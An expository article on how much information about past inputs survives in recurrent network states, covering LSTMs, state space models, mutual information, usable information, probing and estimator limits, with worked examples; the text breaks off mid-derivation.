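# How much input information survives in recurrent hidden states: the measures and what they show

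## Recurrent networks, embeddings and mutual information

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps its record of the sequence in a vector of fixed size. After the network reads "the cat lies on the mat", four words have changed that vector since "cat", and the question is how much information about "cat" it still holds. Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues (2018) used this sentence in *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis* to explain delay, the number of time steps between an input and the state being examined for traces of it. When the network has just read "mat", the word "mat" has delay 0, the second "the" has delay 1, and "cat" has delay 4.

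If the trace has vanished by then, later predictions cannot use it. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "The flights the airline was canceling were full". After "canceling", a language model, which predicts each next word from the words before it, should give "were" a higher probability than "was". To do so, it needs the plural of "flights", again at delay 4, despite the closer, misleading singular "airline".

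### Hidden state and cell state

A network computes with numbers, so it begins with a lookup table that assigns a vector to every word in its vocabulary. The vector for the word at step $t$ is its input embedding, $e_t$. Training sets the values in the table. The lookup doesn't depend on the word's position or neighbours, so both occurrences of "the" in the example sentence have the same embedding.

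A simple recurrent network then combines the embedding with its own previous result:

$$h_t = g(U h_{t-1} + W e_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state at step $t$, $U$ and $W$ are matrices of trained weights that stay the same at every step, and $g$ is a non-linear function such as tanh, which maps each number to between −1 and 1. The starting state $h_0$ is usually all zeros. By the time the network reaches "mat", the embedding of "cat" has gone through $W$ once, $U$ four times and $g$ five times, and the network has added information from another word at each of the four steps after "cat". The network's output at step $t$ depends only on $h_t$.

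Jurafsky and Martin point to a conflict in this design. The same vector has to serve the prediction at hand and also carry material forward for predictions still to come. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, separates the two jobs by adding a second vector, the cell state $c_t$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(U_f h_{t-1} + W_f e_t) \\
i_t &= \sigma(U_i h_{t-1} + W_i e_t) \\
o_t &= \sigma(U_o h_{t-1} + W_o e_t) \\
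\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(U_c h_{t-1} + W_c e_t) \\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t \\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors component by component. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are therefore vectors of fractions. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of each component of the old cell state remains. The candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ is new content computed from the current word and the previous hidden state, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the cell state. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state.

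Consider a component of the cell state that is 0.8 after "cat", with the input gate near 0 for the next four words. If the forget gate stays at 0.95, the component is still about 0.65 when the network reaches "mat", compared with 0.05 if the gate stays at 0.5.

The original LSTM had no forget gate; a later paper added one so that the network could reset its own state. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, ran 5,400 experiments on speech, handwriting and music with the standard design and eight variants of it. They found that the forget gate and the output activation (the tanh around $c_t$) were the most critical components. Erasing information is therefore part of what makes an LSTM work, so losing information about the input is not always a fault.

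The hidden state changes completely at each step, while the cell state keeps part of its old value, so *A Way out of the Odyssey* (2016) describes them as a "fast" and a "slow" state. Together they make up what the LSTM passes from one step to the next. When the output gate is near 0, a component can remain intact in $c_t$ but have almost no effect on $h_t$. A researcher who examines only the hidden state at "mat" might therefore conclude that "cat" is gone, and then find it again two words later when the gate opens. Verwimp and colleagues examined the cell state for their main results, so their numbers do not necessarily apply to hidden states.

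### Time steps and layers

Most practical networks stack several recurrent layers. Each layer takes the hidden states of the layer below as its inputs. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the general rule for layer $l$ in a form equivalent to

$$h_t^{(l)} = g\left(U^{(l)} h_{t-1}^{(l)} + W^{(l)} h_t^{(l-1)}\right), \qquad h_t^{(0)} = e_t$$

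Information therefore travels both from one time step to the next within a layer and from one layer up to the next within a time step. To get from the first-layer state at "cat" to the second-layer state at "mat", it moves four steps forward in time and one layer up. The move up can happen at any of the five words from "cat" to "mat", so there are five routes. Even if the first layer has overwritten its information about "cat" by the time it reaches "mat", the second layer may still hold some that moved up earlier. A measurement of how much information survives must therefore specify both a delay and a layer.

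A bidirectional network adds a second recurrent network that reads the sentence backward, and joins the two hidden states at every position. At "cat", the forward state covers "the cat" and the backward state covers everything from "mat" back to "cat", so the joint vector can also reflect later words. Bidirectional networks also help with whole-sentence tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. Jurafsky and Martin note that the last forward state reflects the end of a sentence more than its beginning, and the usual remedy is to join it to the last backward state. In the example sentence, "cat" has delay 4 in the last forward state and delay 1 in the last backward state. Attention, a weighted average over the hidden states at all positions, also gives the output access to early words.

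### State space models

Recurrence has returned in large language models in the form of state space models, of which Mamba is the best known. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, report that developers now combine such layers with attention layers in large hybrid models that match pure Transformers (networks built on attention) at much lower cost. They write the update of Mamba-2 as

$$h_t = \alpha_t h_{t-1} + \gamma_t B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^{\top} h_t$$

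where $x_t$ is one component of the layer's input, $\alpha_t$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $y_t$ is the output. The scheme is the familiar one: old state, new input, new state. The difference is that no tanh stands between one state and the next. One can read the contribution of "cat" to the state at "mat" straight off the formula, as $\alpha_6\alpha_5\alpha_4\alpha_3$ times what "cat" put in at step 2.

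The factor $\alpha_t$ does roughly the work of a forget gate. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, proved that in the simplest case their update reduces to a classical gated one,

$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t,$$

with a gate $g_t$ that depends on the current input. (An LSTM's gates depend on the previous hidden state too.) They also showed how much that dependence buys. In their selective copying task a model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones. A layer with fixed coefficients reached 18.3% accuracy, and the same architecture with input-dependent coefficients reached 97.0%.

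Other recent designs, including linear attention, use a matrix as the state instead of a vector (*StateFlow*, 2026), but they also update it by a linear rule. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) states that in all of these models, the layer's output depends on the past only through the state. This is why it matters how much input information the state retains. A Transformer avoids this restriction by storing an entry for every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text.

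### Entropy and mutual information

"How much" calls for a unit, and information theory supplies one. The entropy of a random variable $X$ is the average uncertainty about its value,

$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)},$$

in bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) The conditional entropy $H(X|S)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, for someone who has seen $S$. Mutual information is the difference:

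$$I(X;S) = H(X) - H(X|S)$$

*A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (2018) explains the three quantities using a message from Alice to Bob. Entropy is the information content of her message, conditional entropy is the information Bob still lacks after receiving a possibly garbled version, and mutual information is the information he gained. In a recurrent network, the message corresponds to a word and the garbled version to a hidden state.

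Suppose a vocabulary has four equally likely words, "cat", "dog", "mat" and "rug", so the entropy of a word is 2 bits. The hidden state takes one value for "mat", another for "rug", and a third for both "cat" and "dog". Half the time the state identifies the word exactly, and the other half it leaves an even choice between two words, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The conditional entropy of the word given the state is therefore 0.5 bits, and the mutual information is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits.

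When a hidden state merges two words, so that they can't be told apart, the information lost depends on how common the words are. If "cat" makes up half the text, "dog" a quarter, and "mat" and "rug" an eighth each, the entropy is 1.75 bits. A state that merges only "cat" and "dog" holds about 1.06 bits about the word, while one that merges only "mat" and "rug" holds 1.5. A figure in bits is an average over a distribution of text, so a network can lose information about every rare word and still score well.

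### The data processing inequality

Once the state has merged "cat" and "dog", no amount of further computation on that state will separate them. The data processing inequality makes this general. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ form a Markov chain, $A \to B \to C$, meaning that $C$ depends on $A$ only by way of $B$. Then, in the notation of *Towards a Unification of Logic and Information Theory* (2023),

$$I(A;B) \geq I(A;C)$$

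The proof is short. One can count what $B$ and $C$ jointly reveal about $A$ in either order, which gives

$$I(A;B) + I(A;C|B) = I(A;C) + I(A;B|C)$$

The term $I(A;C|B)$ is the information about $A$ that $C$ adds to $B$, and the Markov condition makes it zero. Since $I(A;B|C)$ cannot be negative, the inequality follows. The inequality holds whether the processing is deterministic or noisy.

The state of a trained network varies only with the words it has read. Let $X$ be those words, $S_t$ the full state, and $Y$ any fact about the sentence, such as the identity of its second word or whether its subject is singular or plural. Then $Y \to X \to S_t$ is a Markov chain, so $I(Y;S_t) \leq I(Y;X)$, which means the state can't hold more information about $Y$ than the words do.

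Information about "cat" can increase from one state to the next, because the new state also depends on a new word, which may carry evidence about "cat". If the text continues with "and purrs", a state that had merged "cat" and "dog" is followed by one that indicates "cat" is more likely, although the network never stored the difference. A curve of mutual information against delay, measured on natural text, therefore mixes memory with this kind of inference. Sequences of independent random symbols remove the problem, but they are unlike language. Across layers, the inequality limits the information in the second layer's state at "mat" to what all the first-layer states up to "mat" contain together, which can be more than the state directly beneath it contains.

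The inequality sets an upper limit on the information in a state, and states may reach that limit. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued this for BERT, a Transformer that gives each word a vector dependent on its whole sentence. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so two sentences will almost never produce exactly the same vectors. If no two sentences do, the vectors contain exactly as much information as the sentence. The same reasoning would apply to an idealised recurrent state with unlimited precision, and mutual information would then stay at its maximum at every delay, however faint the trace of the input. Real states have finite precision, and later layers can't use a difference in the twentieth decimal place. This is why researchers are interested in usable information, the part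 that a specified family of decoders can extract, and in blockage, the point past which later computation no longer receives or can no longer read what the embedding carried.

### The embedding as the reference point

Any claim about information loss needs a baseline. For a single word, the natural baseline is its input embedding, the last representation of the word before the network mixes in context. The hidden state already includes context at delay 0, when the word has just been read. In "the cat", for example, the state at "cat" also contains some information about "the". In state space models the mixing can begin earlier, because many of them run a short convolution over neighbouring tokens before the recurrence, so even the input to the recurrent update reflects more than one word.

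Looking up a word's embedding also loses no information, as long as no two words share a vector. The mutual information between the word and its embedding then equals the word's entropy, which is at most 13.4 bits for the 10,921-word vocabulary in the experiments of Verwimp and colleagues. Unlike the word's identity, the embedding is a point in a continuous space, so a researcher can differentiate a hidden state with respect to it, or shift it slightly and measure how the state changes.

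The same baseline also helps avoid overestimating what context contributes. Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much information BERT's vectors and context-free word vectors carry about parts of speech in eleven languages, and BERT's estimates were higher in only five. Most of the information needed to tag a word is in the word itself. If a decoder recovers "noun" from the hidden state at "cat", the network may only have passed the embedding along.

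Embeddings differ in how much of their information a linear classifier can extract. Verwimp and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell singular from plural nouns by their embeddings alone. Accuracy was 87% for embeddings from a language model trained on 900,000 words of text, and 96% for embeddings from one trained on 110 million. If each set gives every word its own vector, both hold the same information about the word in Shannon's sense, despite the difference in accuracy.

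## What it means for information to be retained, lost or blocked

Hidden states, like embeddings, can hold information that a linear classifier fails to extract. When researchers say that a network "remembers" or "forgets" a word, they may mean any of four things.

A claim that a hidden state retains or loses information about an earlier word may concern any of four properties. The first is Shannon information, which is present if some function of the state, however complicated, could tell one earlier word from another. The second is usable information, which is what decoders of a stated kind can get out of the state. The third is sensitivity, the size of the change in the state that follows a small change in the earlier word's embedding, which researchers measure by differentiating the state with respect to that embedding. The fourth is use, meaning that the network's outputs would differ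 if the state did not hold the information. Even in a very small network, a state can score high on one of these and close to zero on another.

### A state that stores its history in binary

Take a network with a single unit, no tanh, and inputs that are fair coin tosses, 0 or 1:

$$h_t = \tfrac{1}{2}h_{t-1} + x_t = x_t + \tfrac{1}{2}x_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{4}x_{t-2} + \dots$$

In binary notation, halving a number moves every digit one place to the right, so the state's digits are the input history with the newest bit first. After the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, the state is 1.0110011 in binary, or 1.3984375. The bit at delay $k$ is 1 if the integer part of $2^k$ times the state is odd, and 0 if it is even. For delay 7 the product is 179, so the first input was a 1. The mutual information between the state and any past bit is 1 bit, the maximum possible, however long the delay.

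The derivative of the state with respect to the same bit is $1/2^k$ at delay $k$, or 1/128 at delay 7. Flipping the first of the eight inputs therefore moves the state only from 1.3984375 to 1.390625.

Now try to recover the bit with a linear decoder, which fits a straight line from the state to the bit. After a long run of inputs the state has variance 1/3, each bit has variance 1/4, and the covariance between the state and the bit at delay $k$ is $2^{-k}/4$. The share of the bit's variance that the best line explains is then

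$$R^2 = \frac{(2^{-k}/4)^2}{\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4}} = \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 4^{-k},$$

which at delay 7 is about 0.005%. Whatever the state, the line's guess at the bit stays between 0.494 and 0.506. It might as well ignore the state.

| Delay | Shannon information, unlimited precision | Shannon information, 8 digits | Derivative | Variance explained by a linear decoder (unlimited precision) |
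|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1/2 | 19% |
| 3 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1/8 | 1.2% |
| 7 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1/128 | 0.005% |
| 8 | 1 bit | 0 | 1/256 | 0.001% |

The 8-digit column describes a state that keeps one binary digit before the point and seven after it, and drops any digits further right at every step. This state retains the last eight inputs in full and loses all earlier ones. The same recurrence therefore shows perfect memory, abrupt loss after delay 7 or gradual decline, depending on the column.

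Derivatives and linear scores shrink together here, but they measure different things. Multiplying the state by 128 raises the derivative at delay 7 to 1 but does not improve the linear decoder. A large derivative does not guarantee much information either. If the network instead keeps a running total, $h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t$, the derivative with respect to every past bit is 1. But after eight tosses the state is a count between 0 and 8, which holds about 0.1 bits about any particular toss.

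A network may retain information without using it, although this distinction does not arise in the one-unit network, which has no later layers. In the sentence about the flights the airline was canceling, a linear decoder may be able to recover from the state at "canceling" that "flights" is plural, while the network still chooses between "was" and "were" based on the nearer noun, "airline". To establish that the network uses the information, a researcher has to change it in the state and see whether the output changes.

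### Why mutual information needs a stated precision

With unlimited precision, the mutual information in the Shannon column would stay at 1 bit even if each step multiplied the old state by 1/10 instead of 1/2. The trace of each input would then shrink by a factor of 10 per step instead of 2. Because mutual information doesn't distinguish these two networks, we can learn little about memory from it.

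The same thing happens in realistic networks. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) considers deterministic networks with strictly increasing non-linearities such as tanh. If the input is continuous, the mutual information between input and hidden layer is infinite. If the input is discrete, the mutual information equals the entropy of the input for almost every choice of weights. Training can't change it in either case. The review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) calls estimating this quantity in a deterministic network "problematic, if not futile". Both papers study feedforward networks, but *On Predictive Information in RNNs* (Dong, Oktay and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about recurrent ones.

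The finite precision of a computer's numbers limits how much information a hidden state can hold, but this limit is too high to be useful. A state of 200 numbers at 32 bits each has room for 6,400 bits, while twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,921 amount to at most 268 bits.

So before the question "how much?" has an interesting answer, somebody has to specify noise, rounding or a restricted decoder. Noise works much as the eight digits do. If one adds to the binary-digit state a random amount spread evenly over an interval 1/128 wide, the result carries about 8 bits about the whole history, however long that history is. Goldfeld and colleagues wanted the noise to belong to the network's own operation, so they trained image classifiers with Gaussian noise on every hidden unit. At a standard deviation of 0.1 the classifiers made about 51 errors on held-out handwritten digits, against 50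 without noise. At 0.5 they made about 2,200. (Dong and colleagues added noise to recurrent states for a related purpose, to test whether forgetting helps prediction.)

In *Information Bottleneck*, Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) trained small networks whose activations were rounded to a few possible values, then computed the mutual information exactly. Because the rounding happens inside the network, later layers receive only the rounded values. If researchers instead round the measurements afterwards, the network still uses differences that are missing from the rounded data.

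### Usable information

The third option, a restricted decoder, leads to a different definition of information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, a set of functions that an observer may use. Each function $f$ takes either a state $s$ or nothing at all (written $\varnothing$) and returns a probability distribution over the fact $Y$ that the observer wants to know. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average surprise that any member of the family can achieve:

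$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|S) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[s](y)\right], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[\varnothing](y)\right]$$

Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(S \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|S)$$

Xu and colleagues require that the family $\mathcal{V}$ always allow the observer to ignore the state, so V-information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, V-information is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear functions that predict the centre of a Gaussian with a fixed spread, V-information is the $R^2$ of linear regression times the variance of $Y$. The last column of the table above therefore measures usable information, in different units.

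V-information has a direction, which the arrow in the notation shows. A linear function can compute the binary-digit state from its inputs without error, because the state is a weighted sum of them. But linear functions can recover almost nothing about an old input from the state.

Unlike Shannon information, V-information can increase through processing. Suppose a second layer recovers the bit at delay 7 by multiplying the state by 128, discarding the fraction, and outputting 1 if the result is odd and 0 if it is even. The mutual information with the old bit stays at 1 bit, but the share of variance that a linear decoder explains rises from 0.005% to 100%.

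Processing a state can make more of its information available to a restricted family of decoders without violating the data processing inequality. Let $g$ be the processing step and $f$ a decoder that works on its output. Shannon's definition lets the observer use any function of the state, including $g$ followed by $f$, so computing $g$ in advance gains nothing. A restricted family may contain $f$ but not this combination, and only then can processing help. For example, to read the bit at delay 7 directly, a decoder has to switch between 0 and 1 a total of 255 times as the state goes from 0 to 2, which no straight line can do.

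Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, but a reader without the key learns almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. They describe V-information as violating the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information more usable. Both accept that the inequality is a theorem about Shannon information and that V-information is a different quantity. In a recurrent network, a word can therefore become easier to read at a later step or in a higher layer even though no new information about it has arrived.

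V-information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues proved that for families of limited complexity, such as linear functions with bounded weights, the estimation error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples, even in high dimensions.

### How strong should the decoder be?

A probe is a decoder trained to predict some property, such as part of speech, from a network's representations. Many researchers prefer simple probes because they worry that a powerful one may learn the task on its own, so that its success is little evidence of what the representation contains.

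Pimentel and colleagues rejected that preference. If probing asks how much information a representation $S$ holds about a property $Y$, they argued, then the target is mutual information, and any probe $q$ provides a lower bound on it:

$$I(Y;S) \geq H(Y) - \mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(y|s)\right]$$

The shortfall is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the true probabilities of $Y$ given $S$ and the probe's estimates. A better probe makes the shortfall smaller, so one should use the best probe available, whatever its size.

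Pimentel and colleagues then applied the argument to probing. If BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information as the sentence, a perfect probe's score measures a property of the language, not of BERT. They concluded that the field needed a rigorous account of "ease of extraction", which they did not try to supply.

Their own experiments show why it was needed. In theory, a vector that identifies the word and its context cannot hold less information about part of speech than a context-free word vector does. Yet in Basque, the best of 50 trained probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about part of speech when it read BERT's vectors and only 0.29 bits when it read context-free ones. The probe had so much difficulty learning from limited data that its results did not reflect how much information the vectors held.

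In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) accepted the mathematics but drew the opposite conclusion, that probing is not meant to measure mutual information. A code that gives every sentence its own arbitrary integer has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation, but the two are not equally useful. A good representation makes properties easier to extract. On this view, probing estimates V-information, and the choice of probe family is a hypothesis about the form in which the network stores the property.

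Hewitt and colleagues used linear softmax probes to measure part-of-speech information in ELMo, a language model that stacks two bidirectional LSTM layers on context-free word vectors. Compared with the word vectors alone, the first LSTM layer yielded 0.20 bits more and the second 0.16 bits more. In this comparison, the probe on the second layer had to find everything there, including information already clear from the word vector. When the probe also received the word vector, so that each layer got credit only for what it added, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits. The gap between the layers halved because much of what the second layer seemed to have lost was information the word vector could still supply.

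A year after the original argument, two of its proponents, Pimentel and Cotterell, revised it in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). They replaced the ideal observer with a learner who has seen $N$ examples, and measured how much a representation reduces that learner's surprise. This "Bayesian mutual information" can be negative, since a learner with wrong expectations may predict worse after seeing the representation. Processing the representation can also increase it. As $N$ grows, it approaches V-information, or mutual information if the learner's hypotheses include the truth. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) similarly measures the length of the shortest message that transmits the labels, so a probe that needs more effort scores worse.

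The binary-digit state shows why the amount of data matters. Suppose a decoder divides the state's range into equal cells and stores the answer for each. It needs two cells to recover the newest bit, and it takes three examples on average to cover both. For the bit at delay 7 it needs 256 cells, which take about 1,570 examples on average to cover. The state retains both bits equally well, but learning to decode the older one takes about 500 times as many examples.

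Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, describe the field as still split between minimal and maximal probes, so they report both. They reconstructed the inputs of image-network layers with a linear decoder and then with progressively wider non-linear ones. Where a layer had a real bottleneck, wider decoders kept recovering more, so the absolute figures are only lower bounds. But in 18 of 20 cases, the linear and widest decoders gave the same result on whether a trained layer preserved more than a random one.

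Much of this dispute seems to come from confusing whether a state contains any trace of a word with whether the rest of the network can use that trace. Pimentel and colleagues are right about the first question, and a weak probe's failure does not prove that the trace is absent. A probe for the second question should resemble the rest of the network, and a stronger one will mislead. A recurrent layer multiplies the previous state by a matrix and passes the result through simple non-linear functions, so a linear decoder is a reasonable approximation of one step. Over several steps and layers the network can compute more than that, so a linear decoder may underestimate what information the network can use.

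### Estimating information from samples

Researchers don't know the true probabilities, so they estimate the number of bits from samples of inputs and states. Each method produces its own kind of error.

The oldest method is to bin and count. It divides the range of each unit into $m$ intervals, replaces each activation with the number of its interval, and computes entropies from how often each combination occurs. For the binary-digit state, 32 equal bins over the range from 0 to 2 would give 5 bits of information and apparent forgetting after delay 4. For the same network, 256 bins would give 8 bits and apparent forgetting after delay 7, so the measured memory span depends on the number of bins. More generally, Lorenzen and colleagues point out that the measured information in a layer of $d$ units with $m$ bins each can never exceed $d \log m$.

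This has caused real trouble. Lorenzen and colleagues recount how Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, using 30 bins and tanh units, saw the information about the input first hold up and then fall during training, and took the fall (compression) as a reason why networks generalise. Saxe and colleagues used 100 bins and ReLU units, which pass positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero, and saw no such fall. Each side accused the other of a faulty analysis. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) then found that bins of fixed width understate compression by comparison with bins that adapt to the activity. In Lorenzen and colleagues' rounded networks, where no estimate was necessary, compression appeared in the last hidden layer with tanh and in no hidden layer with ReLU. Both sides had seen something real, and bin counts alone could not have settled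 it. (Goldfeld and colleagues showed that binned estimates in such networks track how tightly the states cluster.)

With unlimited samples, binning underestimates the information in the state, because the bin number is a function of the state and cannot contain more information than the state does. With few samples, binning can greatly overestimate it. Twenty units with 30 bins each have about $3 \times 10^{29}$ possible combinations of bins, or cells, so every sample lands in its own cell. Each occupied cell then contains a single label, and the estimate is the same as if the state determined the label perfectly, even if the state is pure noise.

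Decoder-based bounds don't require dividing the state space into cells. They use the inequality that Pimentel and colleagues used, which goes back to Barber and Agakov and states that the information is at least the entropy of the word minus the decoder's average surprisal. If the decoder is scored on data it has not seen, the error is an underestimate, but it can be enormous. For example, a decoder whose predicted probability is a linear function of the binary-digit state gives a bound of at most 0.00003 bits for the input at delay 7, when the state actually holds 1 bit about it. The method also requires knowing the entropy of the variable being decoded. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) notes that when this entropy is unknown, one can still compare how much two representations reveal about the same variable, because the unknown term is the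 same for both.

Contrastive bounds replace decoding with matching. Take $K$ inputs and the $K$ states they produced. A trained function $f$, the critic, scores how well each input goes with each state, and the estimate, known as InfoNCE, rewards the critic for scoring the true partner above the rest:

$$I_{\text{NCE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{K\,u_{ii}}{u_{i1} + u_{i2} + \dots + u_{iK}}\right], \qquad u_{ij} = e^{f(x_j,s_i)}$$

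Here $u_{ij}$ is the exponential of the critic's score for input $j$ with state $i$, and the average runs over many such batches and over the $K$ states in each.

Poole and colleagues gave the first full proof that this estimate is a lower bound on mutual information. The estimate also can't exceed $\log K$. The true partner's $u_{ii}$ is one of the $K$ positive terms summed in the denominator, so it can't be larger than the sum. The fraction is therefore at most $K$, and its logarithm at most $\log K$. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) derives the same limit by rewriting the estimate as $\log K$ minus the loss of a classifier that picks one candidate out of $K$, a loss that can't be negative. With 64 candidates, the estimate can't exceed 6 bits, even if the true mutual information is higher.

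For a vocabulary of 10,921 equally likely words, a contrastive estimate needs more than 10,921 candidates to show that a state identifies the word. For example, the 8-digit state holds exactly 8 bits about its history, but even with a perfect critic the bound is about 5.8 bits at $K = 64$ and about 7.2 bits at $K = 256$. The ceiling at $K = 256$ is 8 bits, and the bound falls below it because some of the other candidates happen to share the last eight bits with the true one. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) argues from this kind of shortfall that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information, since no finite $K$ closes the gap. The paper's repair is to add a "none of these" option to the candidates. This determines the scale of the critic's scores, so one can insert them directly into the definition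 of mutual information. The repaired estimate is more accurate, but it is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

Dong and colleagues found that, in recurrent networks, their lower bounds needed a number of samples exponential in the true information. A critic trained for long on a finite dataset also memorised the training pairs and overestimated the information, so they stopped training early and calculated their estimates on separate test data. Because they had added noise of a known kind to the hidden state, they could also compute an upper bound and so limit the true value to a range. This upper bound can't be computed for a deterministic network without added noise.

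McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on any estimator that assumes nothing about the distribution of the data. If a method turns $N$ samples into a lower bound that holds with 99% confidence for every possible distribution, then with probability at least 96% that bound is no higher than $2\ln N + 5$ nats. For a million samples, the limit is about 47 bits, which is enough for one word but far too little for everything a state might hold about a long sentence. In experiments with random symbols, the researcher sets the entropy of the input, so a decoder-based bound can go higher.

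Claims about forgetting are usually based on two estimates, one at a short delay and one at a long delay. If both are lower bounds, their difference is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the loss. A fall of 2 bits may mean that the state has lost 2 bits, or that the later states were harder for the decoder to learn from. Training the same decoder on the same amount of data at each delay helps, as does checking whether a stronger decoder removes the difference.

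### Information blockage

"Information blockage" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term in research on recurrent networks, so anyone who uses it has to define it.

Let a coin toss $Y$ decide which of two words, say "flight" or "flights", stands at step $s$, independently of every other word in the text. The neighbours then give no clue, and only the embedding $e_s$ carries the answer. Let $Z_t$ be everything that the network passes on from step $t$: the hidden and cell states of all its layers, and any stored earlier states that attention can reach. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a family of decoders that stands for the later computation, and $\varepsilon$ a small threshold. Information about $Y$ is blocked at step $t$ if

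$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(e_s \to Y) > \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z_{t'} \to Y) \leq \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } t' \geq t.$$

Because of the words "for every", information that is only temporarily hidden does not count as blocked. An example is a component of an LSTM's cell state behind an output gate that opens two words later. To locate a blockage between layers, one replaces $Z_t$ with everything that passes above a given layer. The decoders in $\mathcal{V}$ should have no more direct access to the information than the network itself has. A decoder that reads the cell state directly may find something that later layers never receive, if those layers receive the cell state only through the output gate. Whether information counts as blocked can depend on $\mathcal{V}$ and $\varepsilon$, so a claim of blockage should state both.

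Information can fail to get through in three ways. The first is that it never enters the state. In an LSTM this happens when all four input matrices map the two embeddings to the same result, and very nearly happens when the input gate is close to 0 as the word arrives. In the 8-digit example, dividing every input by 512 before adding it would also keep the information out, because the smallest step the state can represent is 1/128.

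The state can also hold information for a time and then lose it when later input overwrites it. The 8-digit state loses the ninth-newest bit this way, and an LSTM loses the earlier value of a cell-state component when that component's forget gate drops to 0. If later inputs are independent of everything before them, the data processing inequality implies that the loss is permanent, and no later layer can recover the information unless it stored a copy before the overwrite.

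Information is blocked when it is still in the state but later computation cannot read it. The bit at delay 7 is blocked if everything downstream is linear. A different reader could recover blocked information, whereas keeping information that would otherwise be overwritten requires changing the recurrence. The three cases do not cover whether a network uses the information it can read, so readable information that goes unused is not blocked.

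A layer may lose information because of its architecture or because of what training did to its weights. Spiridonov and colleagues separated these causes in image networks by comparing each trained layer with a randomly initialised one of the same shape. A narrow layer loses part of its input whatever its weights are, so only the difference between the trained and random layers reflects training. The same comparison is possible for a recurrent layer.

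To tell the cases apart, one can train a strong decoder on the state just after the word arrives and again at the later step. Success at first and failure later suggests overwriting. If the strong decoder still succeeds at the later step but one modelled on the network fails, the information is present but the network can't read it. A decoder that succeeds on new data proves that the information is there, but one that fails may have been too weak or trained on too little data. Proving that the information is gone requires an upper limit on what the state can hold, as with the 8-digit state, which cannot hold a ninth bit. Such a limit is rarely available for trained LSTMs, so "overwritten" often means that no decoder tried so far could find the word.

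## How fast earlier inputs fade from a state of fixed size

Nobody can calculate exactly how much a trained LSTM's state still holds about an old word. For a linear network with one unit, the calculation is short:

$$h_t = a h_{t-1} + x_t = x_t + a x_{t-1} + a^2 x_{t-2} + \dots$$

Let $a$ lie between 0 and 1, and let the inputs be independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The binary-digit network had the same form, with $a = 1/2$ and coin tosses as inputs, and it stored each toss in its own digit. Gaussian inputs can take any value, so their contributions to the sum overlap, and all the others act as noise when we try to recover one of them.

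The contributions are independent, so their variances add up to $1 + a^2 + a^4 + \dots = 1/(1-a^2)$. The covariance between the state and the input at delay $k$ is $a^k$. The squared correlation, which is the share of the input's variance that the state explains, is therefore

$$\rho_k^2 = \frac{(a^k)^2}{1/(1-a^2)} = a^{2k}(1-a^2).$$

For Gaussian variables this number determines the mutual information. Seeing the state reduces the variance of the input from 1 to $1-\rho_k^2$, and each halving of a Gaussian's variance lowers its entropy by half a bit, so

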